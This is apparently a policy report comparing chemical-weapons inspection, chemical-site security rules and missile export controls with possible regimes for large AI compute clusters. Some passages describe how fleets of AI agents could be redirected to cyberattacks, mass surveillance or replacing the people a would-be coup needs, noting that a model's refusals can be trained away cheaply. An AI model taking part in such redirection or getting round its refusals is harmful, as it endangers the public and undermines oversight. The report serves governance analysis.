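# How states regulate civilian assets that could be turned into force, and what this implies for AI compute

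## What latent coercive capacity is, and how compute could hold it

Latent coercive capacity is the potential of a civilian asset or organisation to be used for force or compulsion. A rocket that puts weather satellites into orbit could, with a different payload, deliver a warhead. A plant that makes pesticide has much of the equipment needed to make nerve agent, and a company that guards warehouses employs people who could seize a building. States have regulated such assets for decades. They inspect chemical plants, restrict the sale of missile parts, license launches and security firms, and keep powers to take command of private property in an emergency. In other cases they punish only the harmful use of an asset.

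Large installations of chips for artificial intelligence (AI) now raise the same problem. Their owners built them to answer questions, write software and rank advertisements, but their processing power, known as compute, could also run attacks on computer networks or help monitor a population. How a state should treat these installations, and the AI systems that run on them, depends partly on how closely they resemble the older cases.

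Conversion is the step from civilian to coercive use, including adding whatever is needed, such as a warhead, weapons or new instructions. Conversion time is how long that step takes once someone decides on it. Nearly everything has some latent coercive capacity, including trucks and kitchen knives, so the term is useful only as a matter of degree. This capacity matters most where the potential force is large and what must be added is small or quick to supply.

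### Weapons, dual-use goods and economic leverage

A weapon needs no further conversion before it can be used. A missile in a silo can be launched on an order, while a space rocket would first need a warhead and a good deal of engineering. The difference matters for policy because a state can ban a weapon outright, whereas banning space rockets would mean giving up satellites.

The nearest legal term is "dual use". *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, uses the definition in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries. Dual-use items are goods, software and technology that can serve both civilian and military purposes, and exporters need a licence to send listed items abroad. The category is in some ways narrower than latent coercive capacity. It covers items that cross a border, so it excludes a domestic security firm,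 and it centres on military use, so it leaves out most policing and repression at home. It is also wider in one way, because a single advanced chip can require an export licence even though nobody can coerce anyone with one chip. The Centre for Future Generations notes that several American universities hold 100 to 300 high-end AI chips for research, and that treating each chip as a dual-use technology may be an overreaction.

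Economic leverage works by withholding something, as when a state stops exporting chips or a cloud company closes a customer's account. Coercion here means acting on the target's own body, property or machines without consent, as the cloud company would if it broke into the customer's network. The line blurs when people cannot do without the service. A satellite operator that switches off an army's communications during a battle has only withheld a service, but soldiers may die as a result.

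### Five questions to ask of any such asset

The answers below cover what someone must add to convert the asset, how long conversion takes, whether outsiders can see it, who gives the order, and how much control burdens civilian users. They are rough and describe a typical case of each kind of asset.

| | Space rocket | Satellite network | Chemical plant | Security firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to add | A warhead, a re-entry vehicle and guidance to a target on the ground | Military terminals and a decision to serve an army | Precursor chemicals, a changed process and munitions to fill | New orders, and weapons if the guards have none |
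| Conversion time | Months to years; less if a suitable warhead exists | Hours to days | Weeks to months | Hours to days |
| Visible to outsiders? | The launch is; the payload rarely is | Hardly, as military and civilian traffic share satellites | To an inspector inside; much less from above | Guards and vehicles are; their purpose is not until they move |
| Who gives the order | The launch company, or a state that directs it | The operator, from a control room | The plant's owner, or a state that directs it | The owner or client, through guards who can refuse |
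| Cost of control to civilians | Slower and dearer launches, fewer foreign sales | Gaps in coverage, less privacy | Inspectors' visits, some risk to trade secrets | Dearer guarding, background checks on staff |

Converting the rocket or the chemical plant to use as force requires a physical addition, which takes time to make and which an inspector can look for. The satellite network and the security firm can be converted mostly by changing their orders.

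How easily a state can tell military from civilian use of a technology depends on the country that holds it as well as on the technology. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, calls this "distinguishability". Kot argues that it is lower where private firms answer closely to the state and where civilian and military industry overlap, because foreigners then expect any civilian technology to reach the army. On this view, a data centre that looks harmless in one country could look threatening in another. The evidence comes from a single case, American export controls on China, and Kot warns against generalising from it.

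### Clusters, training, inference and agents

An AI chip performs very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. One such calculation is a FLOP, or floating-point operation. Total FLOP measures how much computation went into building an AI model, and FLOP per second measures how fast a chip or group of chips can work. A cluster is a large number of AI chips linked to work on one task. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the chips need not share a building, but builders usually put them together because communication over distance wastes time.

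Training builds a model by processing huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model, and an operator can run many copies at once. The same chips can generally do both, so an operator can use a cluster for training one month and inference the next.

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, whereas a chatbot produces an answer and stops. The agent's model receives the goal and the current situation and outputs a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which outputs the next command. The commands may run code, send messages or use accounts, so what an agent can do depends on its access as much as on its skill. An agent fleet is many agents running at once under the direction of one person or organisation.

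Compute attracts regulators because it is the easiest part of AI to control. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that a supplier can count and refuse to sell, and large clusters draw enough power to be hard to hide. But controls on large clusters would miss small, specialised models for military use, which they concede could be dangerous while needing little compute.

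### The forms of coercion compute could supply

Cyberattacks need the least extra equipment. An AI agent that searches a company's software for flaws so that engineers can fix them does much of what an attacker does. To use it for an attack, someone has to give it different targets, a network connection and instructions to exploit the flaws. More compute allows more attempts against more targets at the same time. Attacks on a power grid or a hospital can cause physical damage.

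Governments have long been able to collect far more letters, calls and messages than they had staff to review. A model that summarises customer complaints can also read intercepted messages and flag the people who are planning a strike. Compute alone doesn't give a state access to those messages, but many states already have that access. Police can use surveillance to identify whom to arrest, although surveillance is not force in itself.

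A cluster can help direct weapons by picking targets out of drone footage or planning routes for thousands of aircraft, but someone still has to supply the aircraft, the explosives and a radio link that survives jamming. Compute can also help design weapons. In a 2022 rule that Kot quotes, the US Department of Commerce said that China's military had used supercomputers to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The department was justifying its own export controls, and its statement concerned supercomputers in general, not only AI clusters.

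In the last and less familiar form, AI agents replace some of the people needed to use force. Using force on a large scale has required many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police, clerks, technicians and translators, who can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist. If agents did enough of that work, a leader would need fewer willing people, which is the starting point of the argument that AI could enable a coup. Agents can take over office work far more easily than physical work. For example, an agent can draw up a list of people to detain, but it would need robots to detain them.

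### An illustrative cluster

Suppose a hypothetical site has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, reaches about twice that speed (1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation estimates the size of data centres.

During training, chips spend part of their time waiting for one another, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed. Together they perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run and estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would occupy this cluster for nearly five months. Developers rarely publish such figures, so newer models may well have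 needed more.

Now suppose the same cluster runs a finished model. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chips use less of their speed here because they must fetch the model's parameters from memory for each new token. If they use 10 per cent, the cluster performs 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The cluster therefore produces about 5 × 10⁷ tokens per second, enough for a million agents that each write 50 tokens per second. That is about 37 English words per second for each agent, much faster than anyone reads.

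The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the compute needed for surveillance. The cluster could process 4.3 × 10¹² tokens a day. For a population of 100 million, that is about 43,000 tokens per person, or around 30,000 words, which is more than most people write or say over the phone in a day.

The figure of a million agents is rough. Agents read far more than they write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* models their requests as 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. Operators can store earlier work so that the chips don't have to reprocess the same text, but a fleet that kept reading new material could be ten or more times smaller. The fleet could also be larger, because agents often sit idle while a program runs, which lets a cluster keep more of them open.

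Training a new model for a coercive purpose takes weeks, but redirecting one that is already running takes only new instructions, which may be a page of text. Redirection is slower if the developer has trained the model to refuse such work, because someone must first find a way around the refusals or train them away, though that usually needs far less compute than the original training. It is also slower if the agents lack access to the target. Agents that handle invoices, for example, have no passwords for a power grid and must first get in. Neither obstacle is comparable to manufacturing a warhead, so a fleet of agents is close to the security firm in conversion time, but it has no human guards who might refuse.

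### How much compute exists, and who has it

Real sites have outgrown the example. Epoch AI expresses their size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match a site's performance at 8-bit precision. By that measure the illustrative cluster comes to about 50,000. A site of 100,000 held the world record in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months. These were the five largest sites in late 2026:

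| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

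Under the example's assumptions, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day, or run about 29 million agents. Both figures treat the whole site as one cluster, which it may not be, because an operator can divide a site among several users and jobs (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). Larger sites are coming, including Meta's Hyperion, which is due to reach about 3.7 million H100-equivalents in 2028.

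Counting FLOP per second understates how quickly the capacity to run AI agents is growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that this capacity rose 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute measured in 8-bit operations. The rates differ because inference also depends on memory and on the links between chips. The *Compute Forecast* of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 one leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6 per cent of its compute. This projection assumes large gains in software efficiency.

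Most of this capacity is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 there and about 10 per cent in China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share of the world's high-performance AI compute at less than 5 per cent. The Chinese figure is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese systems as a lower bound, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Even so, individual Chinese sites look small beside the American ones. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

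Governments already see AI data centres as strategic. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Iran's military has publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the Gulf, including OpenAI's Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Armies also threaten ports and power stations, so such threats are evidence that the sites are valuable but little evidence that they could be used for coercion.

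Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But the company that owns the chips is often not the one whose models run on them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million. So at most large sites, at least two parties have some control over how the compute is used. The developer writes the instructions, the owner of the building can cut the power, and a government may be able to direct both.

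Outsiders can observe data centres much better than the work done inside them. Epoch AI finds sites from satellite images of cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and checks them against building permits. About 80 per cent of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Construction is also slow enough to track. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, builders began clearing land for the data centre of that name in February 2025, and the first 278,000 H100-equivalents came online that October. But Epoch AI sometimes cannot establish who uses a site, because rental agreements are often secret, and satellite images would not show whether AI agents already running there had been given new instructions.

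Any control on these sites would affect a great many ordinary users. OpenAI serves around one billion people, and in 2025 it used about half of its compute to serve them and the other half for research and training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes how Google and Meta use their chips for search, recommendations and advertising as well as for their AI laboratories, and how cloud companies rent theirs to other businesses. The five leading AI developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million. On those figures, roughly two-thirds of the world's AI compute served other purposes. Some of that was at Google and Meta, because the count for those two includes only their AI laboratories, not search and advertising.

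## Declaring and inspecting plants, as chemical weapons law does

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company may own equipment that could make nerve agent, as long as its government declares the plant, international inspectors can visit it and nobody uses it for a forbidden purpose. The same rule for compute would let an operator build a cluster of any size if it declared the site, admitted inspectors and did not use the chips for forbidden purposes.

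The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. It has 193 member states, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which its founders modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites.

### A ban on purposes

Under the treaty, any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making a toxic chemical) is a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, and the treaty uses it in place of a complete list of weapons. A waterworks can store tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a weapon when an army packs it into shells. Quantity is evidence of intent, so a waterworks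 with fifty times the chlorine it could use would have to explain the surplus.

Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, and military uses unconnected with chemical weapons, according to the treaty text published by India's national authority, NACWC. Police may also use riot-control agents such as the tear gas CS, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that several samples from the battlefield in Ukraine contained CS.

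The criterion covers a toxic chemical even if the treaty's drafters did not foresee its use as a weapon. In February 2026, for example, five European governments said they had concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Chemists have made it in laboratories since the 1990s, when they hoped to turn it into a painkiller. Epibatidine is on none of the treaty's lists, but the Director-General replied that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people counts as use of a chemical weapon, whatever the chemical's origin.

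### The schedules and the tonnage limits

Almost any chemical plant could in principle be used to violate the general purpose criterion, so inspectors cannot use it to decide where to look. The treaty therefore sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, based on how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. A fourth class covers plants that make large amounts of other organic (carbon-based) chemicals. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for firms that face inspection, explains that these plants matter because their equipment is versatile.

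| Class | Typical contents | Declaration above (per year) | Inspection above (per year) | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve agents, ricin; almost no civilian use | Any production facility, except laboratories making under 100 g for research or medicine | Any declared facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Precursors with some commercial use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
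| Schedule 3 | Phosgene and other chemicals that industry uses in bulk | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemical plants | Unlisted chemicals, from solvents to drug ingredients | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The limit is lower for phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine because nerve agents and mustard gas contain these elements, so a plant that already handles them is closer to making a weapon. A state may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medicine or protection, according to the treaty text in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

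Inspection limits are generally ten times the declaration limits, according to NACWC's *Thresholds*, so the OPCW learns about many sites that it has no routine right to visit. A company in the UK cannot avoid declaration by splitting production among plants on the same site, because the limit applies to their combined output. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) gives the example of three plants on one site that make 20, 25 and 15 kg of a chemical with a 100 kg declaration limit. The company declares nothing because the total is 60 kg, but it would have to report on all three plants if the total passed 100 kg.

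### How inspectors choose sites

The OPCW weighs risk when deciding how often to inspect Schedule 2 sites. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*, lists factors including the toxicity of the chemicals, the quantities on site and the plant's "convertibility" to making toxic chemicals and filling munitions with them. In this report's terms, inspectors estimate conversion time and visit plants more often if they could be converted quickly.

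A computer randomly selects unlisted organic chemical plants for inspection, weighting the draw by geography and by what the OPCW knows about each plant. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX* caps each country's combined yearly visits to Schedule 3 sites and unlisted plants at three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites in those two classes, or at 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive up to eight visits a year. A country with 1,000 can receive at most 20, which is an average of one visit per site every 50 years. The cap protects large chemical industries from constant visits, but it also makes inspections per site least frequent in the countries with the most sites.

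The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, including 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at other organic chemical plants. States declare several thousand industrial sites. The OPCW plans 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, although the Director-General warned that rising travel costs and insecurity could prevent it from carrying out the 2026 plan. The UK supported restoring the number to 241 in its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

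The inspections depend on declarations that often arrive late. For activities in 2024, 90 states declared something, 21 of them after the deadline, and another 11 reported that they had nothing to declare, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

### One plant's year

Suppose an English factory uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical and mustard gas precursor, a year to make ink. That amount is above both the one-tonne threshold for declaration and the ten-tonne threshold for inspection.

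States must tell the OPCW by about 1 November what each Schedule 2 site expects to do in the following year, including how much of the chemical it will use and when. The company has to send its figures to the British authorities well before then. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*, Britain filed its forecast for 2026 on 23 September 2025. If the factory later plans an extra production run, Britain must declare it at least five days before the run begins. By 31 March, Britain must also report how much the factory bought, used, imported and exported in the year just ended, and for what purpose.

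Inspectors visit each British Schedule 2 site every three or four years on average. Officials telephone the company at least 48 hours before the team arrives. The team usually has two to four inspectors, and British officials escort it throughout. The company first gives a briefing of up to three hours on the site and its products. The inspectors then walk through the plant, following the chemical from the delivery bay through the pipes and reactors to storage and waste treatment. They also ask to see laboratories, disused buildings and the first-aid room, where a stock of nerve-agent antidote would be suspicious if the plant only made a product such as ink.

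Back in the office, they check the accounts against the chemistry. Matter does not disappear, so what came in must equal what went out plus what remains. This calculation is called a mass balance:

| Thiodiglycol, one year | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 2.0 |
| Purchases | 15.0 |
| **To account for** | **17.0** |
| Used in ink | 14.4 |
| Lost as waste | 0.2 |
| Stock on 31 December | 2.3 |
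| **Accounted for** | **16.9** |

The missing 0.1 tonnes may be a measuring error or a spill, and the company has to show which. The inspectors can compare its purchases with invoices and its ink output with sales records. Occasionally they ask for samples, watch factory staff draw them, and test them for undeclared chemicals.

The company can limit what inspectors see under a procedure called managed access. It can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection, log off computers, remove papers or limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive room. It can also let inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet at random instead of opening every one. A company that uses these measures must still show that it has complied, and the UK government tells companies to use them sparingly because routine concealment arouses suspicion.

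Most discrepancies are small, such as a wrong address or the wrong number of plants, and the company corrects them in its next declaration. The most serious finding is an "uncertainty", which inspectors note when missing records prevent a mass balance or when the site denies them the access they need to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals. They do not have to prove that anyone made a weapon. In Britain, failing to keep adequate records is itself an offence.

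### Challenge inspections

Routine visits cover only declared sites, but a member state can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another's territory. The accused state gets 12 hours' notice, cannot refuse, and must admit a team for up to 84 hours. But it can negotiate the boundary of the search area and manage inspectors' access inside it. Under the American rules, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that achieves their purpose, and they need a warrant if a site's owner does not consent.

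No state has yet demanded a challenge inspection, according to the UK government, although Britain and others have held practice exercises with the OPCW. The reasons are probably political. The accuser must formally state its suspicions and may have to reveal how it learned where to look. If the team finds nothing, perhaps because the evidence was removed before it arrived, the accused state can claim that inspectors have cleared it.

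States also have gentler options. Ukraine asked for technical assistance from the OPCW, whose experts have made three visits. After allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan, the governments concerned began a dialogue under the OPCW's governing council. The Director-General said his staff had no authority to act there on their own initiative. The OPCW can search an undeclared site only if another government requests it, and no government has done so.

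### What small plants and determined states expose

A state need not declare a plant that makes 150 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals a year, because the limit is 200 tonnes. If the plant could make nerve agent at the same rate, it would produce more than one tonne in three days, and one tonne is the most a state may lawfully hold. Actual conversion would take longer, because the plant would need precursors, protective enclosures and skilled staff. Even so, a limit that suits bulk industry exempts plants large enough to make dangerous amounts of nerve agent.

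Small plants are often the most adaptable as well, because many make batches to order and clean out the reactors between jobs. Even those large enough to be on the list report only the previous year's output, in broad ranges such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. If such a plant changed its product in March, its next declaration would come a year later and might look the same.

National law leaves further gaps. The OPCW (2024) counted 113 states whose laws fully require operators to declare these plants and 110 whose laws fully provide for inspectors' access. On those figures, about two in five member states had incomplete laws on each point.

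Syria is the hardest case because the state deceived the inspectors. It joined the treaty in 2013 and declared its weapons. OPCW staff have since identified 26 problems in its declarations and settled seven of them. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons programme. In January 2026 the OPCW concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in 2016. The attack injured 35 people. The treaty did not stop Syria, but inspectors had grounds to dispute its account long before its government fell.

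### Guarding plants from outsiders

OPCW inspectors check on a plant's owner and government, but do little to stop outsiders from stealing a chemical or blowing up a tank. The US Department of Homeland Security introduced the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007 to prevent such theft and sabotage. Sites had to report holding more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals. The department then assessed the danger and placed high-risk sites in four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous.

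Each high-risk site then wrote a security plan to meet 18 performance standards, which covered matters such as fences, deliveries, computer security and staff background checks. The standards set the required results and left the methods to the owner. For example, a site had to be able to detect and delay an intruder, but could use walls, guards or cameras to do it. Sites in higher tiers had to achieve more, and federal inspectors checked that each site followed its plan.

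Congress let the programme's authority expire on 28 July 2023, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has no expiry date. After the programme lapsed, the department could not enforce sites' plans, screen their staff against the terrorist watch list or compel sites to report their chemicals. Two years later Congress had not restored the programme, and the department could offer only voluntary advice.

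Tiers and performance standards would suit data centres well. A site that holds a highly capable model could face stricter rules against theft than one that serves video, and the operator could choose how to meet them. But such rules work only if the owner wants to keep the asset safe, and they would not help if the owner, or a government directing the owner, decided to turn the asset into force.

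### A chemical-style regime for clusters

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) draws on the OPCW in its plan for a "pause button" on AI development. Under this plan, states would declare their data centres to an international body, inspectors would audit the large ones, and a state could demand a challenge inspection of a site it suspected. A registry would track advanced chips from the factory onwards.

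They copy the inspectors but not the general purpose criterion. They set limits by size, with 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of a first ceiling on training. The limits are meant to stop anyone from building a dangerously capable model, whatever its purpose. Such a rule would ban a harmless model that was too large, but it would not cover a fleet of agents that used an existing model to attack a power grid, because the attack would need no new training run.

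Under a closer copy of the chemical regime, operators would declare each large cluster's location, owner, chips and main users, and forecast how they would divide its computing time between training and inference. Inspectors would visit some sites when they suspected a violation and others at random. The law would also forbid anyone to use compute, or prepare to use it, for listed purposes such as attacks on hospitals and power grids, regardless of which model or how many chips they used.

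The best argument for this design is that a ban on purposes rarely needs updating. States first amended the chemical schedules in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, adding the Novichok family of nerve agents after an attack in the English city of Salisbury. The general purpose criterion had already covered those agents. AI changes much faster than chemistry, so a list of dangerous models or chips would need constant revision, but a ban on using AI to attack hospitals would not.

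Declarations of AI clusters should also be easier to check than those of chemical plants. A 150-tonne plant can go unnoticed on an industrial estate, but Epoch AI already finds the leading AI sites from satellite images, so an operator that failed to declare one would probably be caught. Inspectors would also have far fewer large sites to cover than the OPCW has. But they could not adopt the OPCW's cap on visits per country, because a low cap would protect the United States, which has the most sites subject to inspection.

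The burden of inspections could be modest. Britain has a substantial chemical industry but receives about ten OPCW inspections a year, and many last no more than a day. Ordinary users of a compute cluster might never notice an inspection.

### When the only evidence is a record

The chemical regime works because physical evidence can contradict a false declaration. In August 2025 a sample that OPCW inspectors took at an undeclared site in Syria tested positive for a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. In January 2026 they went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 cylinders and learned that someone had removed them a month earlier. Syrian officials said the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard, and the inspectors found possible pieces of them there. Instructions to a fleet of AI agents leave no comparable evidence, because an operator can delete them within seconds and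 the chips are then in the same state as before.

Inspectors could still attempt a kind of mass balance. The previous section's hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours available in a year, and the law could require its operator to account for all of them. If the records fell short by 0.6 per cent, the same proportion as the ink factory's missing thiodiglycol, the unaccounted-for chip-hours would be enough to run about 6,000 agents all year. Faults and idle time could easily explain a gap of that size.

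Even complete records of chip-hours would not show what the chips were used for. Thiodiglycol used to make ink cannot also have been used to make mustard gas, so records that balance give some evidence of purpose. But the total of chip-hours is the same whether agents searched for flaws in a customer's software or a hospital's. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to read the agents' instructions and see which computers they contacted.

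That makes managed access much harder. An inspector can establish that a plant contains no nerve agent without learning how the company makes its ink. In a data centre, an inspector would have to examine the customers' data and the developer's model to learn the purpose of the computing, and these are what the operator most wants to hide. Wasil and colleagues point out that the United States rejected a proposed way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared exposing companies' proprietary information. That treaty bans biological weapons but provides no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union, a party to it, ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. A ban on coercive computing would have much the same weakness if its inspectors could not read the instructions.

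Good record-keeping rules would help somewhat. The law could treat missing logs as a failure in themselves, as the OPCW treats missing chemical records, so that deleting them would bring a penalty. Inspectors could also compare the records of the chips' owner, the AI developer and the company that carries the network traffic, so a false account would have to match all three. This would be a real check on a rogue company but a weak one on a government that can give orders to all three. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that the chips themselves issue tamper-proof receipts for their calculations, but they estimate that the most secure version needs several more years of research. A receipt also wouldn't necessarily reveal what a calculation was for.

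Governments would also have to agree on which purposes to forbid. They could accept the chemical ban partly because few still wanted the weapons, but many want AI for cyber operations and for choosing targets. The convention permits military activity that does not involve chemical weapons, and governments would sign a compute treaty only if it had a similar exception. If the drafters also copied the convention's exception for law enforcement, which lets police use tear gas, a government could declare a cluster, admit inspectors and still use the cluster to read its citizens' messages without breaking the treaty.

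## Controlling who can buy the key parts, from missiles to AI chips

If inspectors cannot tell what a cluster's chips are doing, a state can act earlier and decide who gets the chips. Supporters argue that a seller loses most of its influence over a part once the buyer has it, so any refusal has to come before the sale. This works only if the part is essential, hard to make and available from only a few suppliers. Large rockets met those conditions in the 1980s, and advanced AI chips largely meet them today.

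### Why a space launcher counts as a missile

In April 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement to restrict exports of missiles, drones and their parts. It now has 35 members, which aim to stop the spread of vehicles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Their rules also cover civilian space launchers.

Space launchers and ballistic missiles both use stages, powerful engines and a guidance system to carry a payload above the atmosphere. A launcher leaves its payload in orbit, while a missile's payload falls on a target. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) describes their technology as "virtually identical", although its guidelines say the regime is "not designed to impede national space programs" that could not contribute to such weapons. A government that sold a launcher because it trusted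 the buyer's peaceful plans could not take the rocket back if those plans changed. Members therefore first consider how much a rocket can carry and how far.

The Missile Technology Control Regime's main threshold is a payload of 500 kg and a range of 300 km. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, the founders considered 500 kg the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead and 300 km the shortest useful distance for a strategic strike. In 1993 members extended the regime to chemical and biological weapons, which can be much lighter. Many more rockets and drones can carry a light payload, so members then had to judge a buyer's intentions as well as a rocket's or drone's performance.

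### Two categories and no treaty

Category I contains complete rockets and drones above the line, along with major parts such as stages, engines, guidance systems and re-entry vehicles. Members should treat any request for these with a "strong presumption to deny", whatever the buyer's stated purpose, and approve one only rarely. When they do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the buyer's government must give a binding promise not to pass on the item or copies of it, and the seller's government must take responsibility for making sure that the buyer keeps to the declared use. Members may never export a factory for Category I systems, since it would let the buyer make as many as it likes.

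Category II covers rockets and drones that can fly 300 km with a lighter load, as well as propellants, materials and smaller components, many of which have other civilian uses. Members have more freedom to approve these sales. They must also be able to stop the export of an unlisted item after warning the exporter that the buyer may want it for a delivery system. Without this "catch-all" power, a buyer could seek out parts that fall just outside the list.

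No treaty binds the members. They change the list and admit newcomers by consensus, so Italy could block India's application in 2015, a year before India joined. But each government decides on its own exports, and no member can veto another's sale. The regime has no penalties, but American law does. If a foreign company or government sells controlled items, the United States can bar it from American government contracts and arms purchases, typically for two years, according to the Arms Control Association.

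### The American reinterpretations of 2025

From 1993 the United States was stricter than the guidelines required. It generally refused to export Category I items to countries outside the regime, and it avoided helping new launcher programmes even in member countries. President Biden relaxed this policy in January 2025. In *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025), the White House promised more flexible, case-by-case review of some missiles, drones and space launchers for partners with strong export controls. One reason, according to Breaking Defense (2025), was that long-range drones and space systems are no longer rare.

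Van Diepen, a former American non-proliferation official, objected in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that the change undermined the case for treating space launchers and missiles alike. He pointed out that the United States would now help some non-members build launchers while still refusing to help them build military missiles. Western governments had opposed the space programmes of Iran and North Korea by arguing that a launcher is essentially a missile. Other suppliers could now use the American distinction to justify sending "space" technology to their own friends. The ban on exporting factories stayed in place.

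In 2020 the first Trump administration moved some large drones that fly slower than 800 km per hour into Category II. On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review requests for military drones much as it reviews requests for fighter aircraft, which the regime does not cover. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that the change opened the way for a sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* makes the reasonable technical argument that many drones meet the 1987 definition without posing the nuclear threat its drafters had in mind. But officials also gave a commercial motive. One told reporters that the policy would make the United States the leading supplier of drones instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China, according to Kuramitsu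 (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

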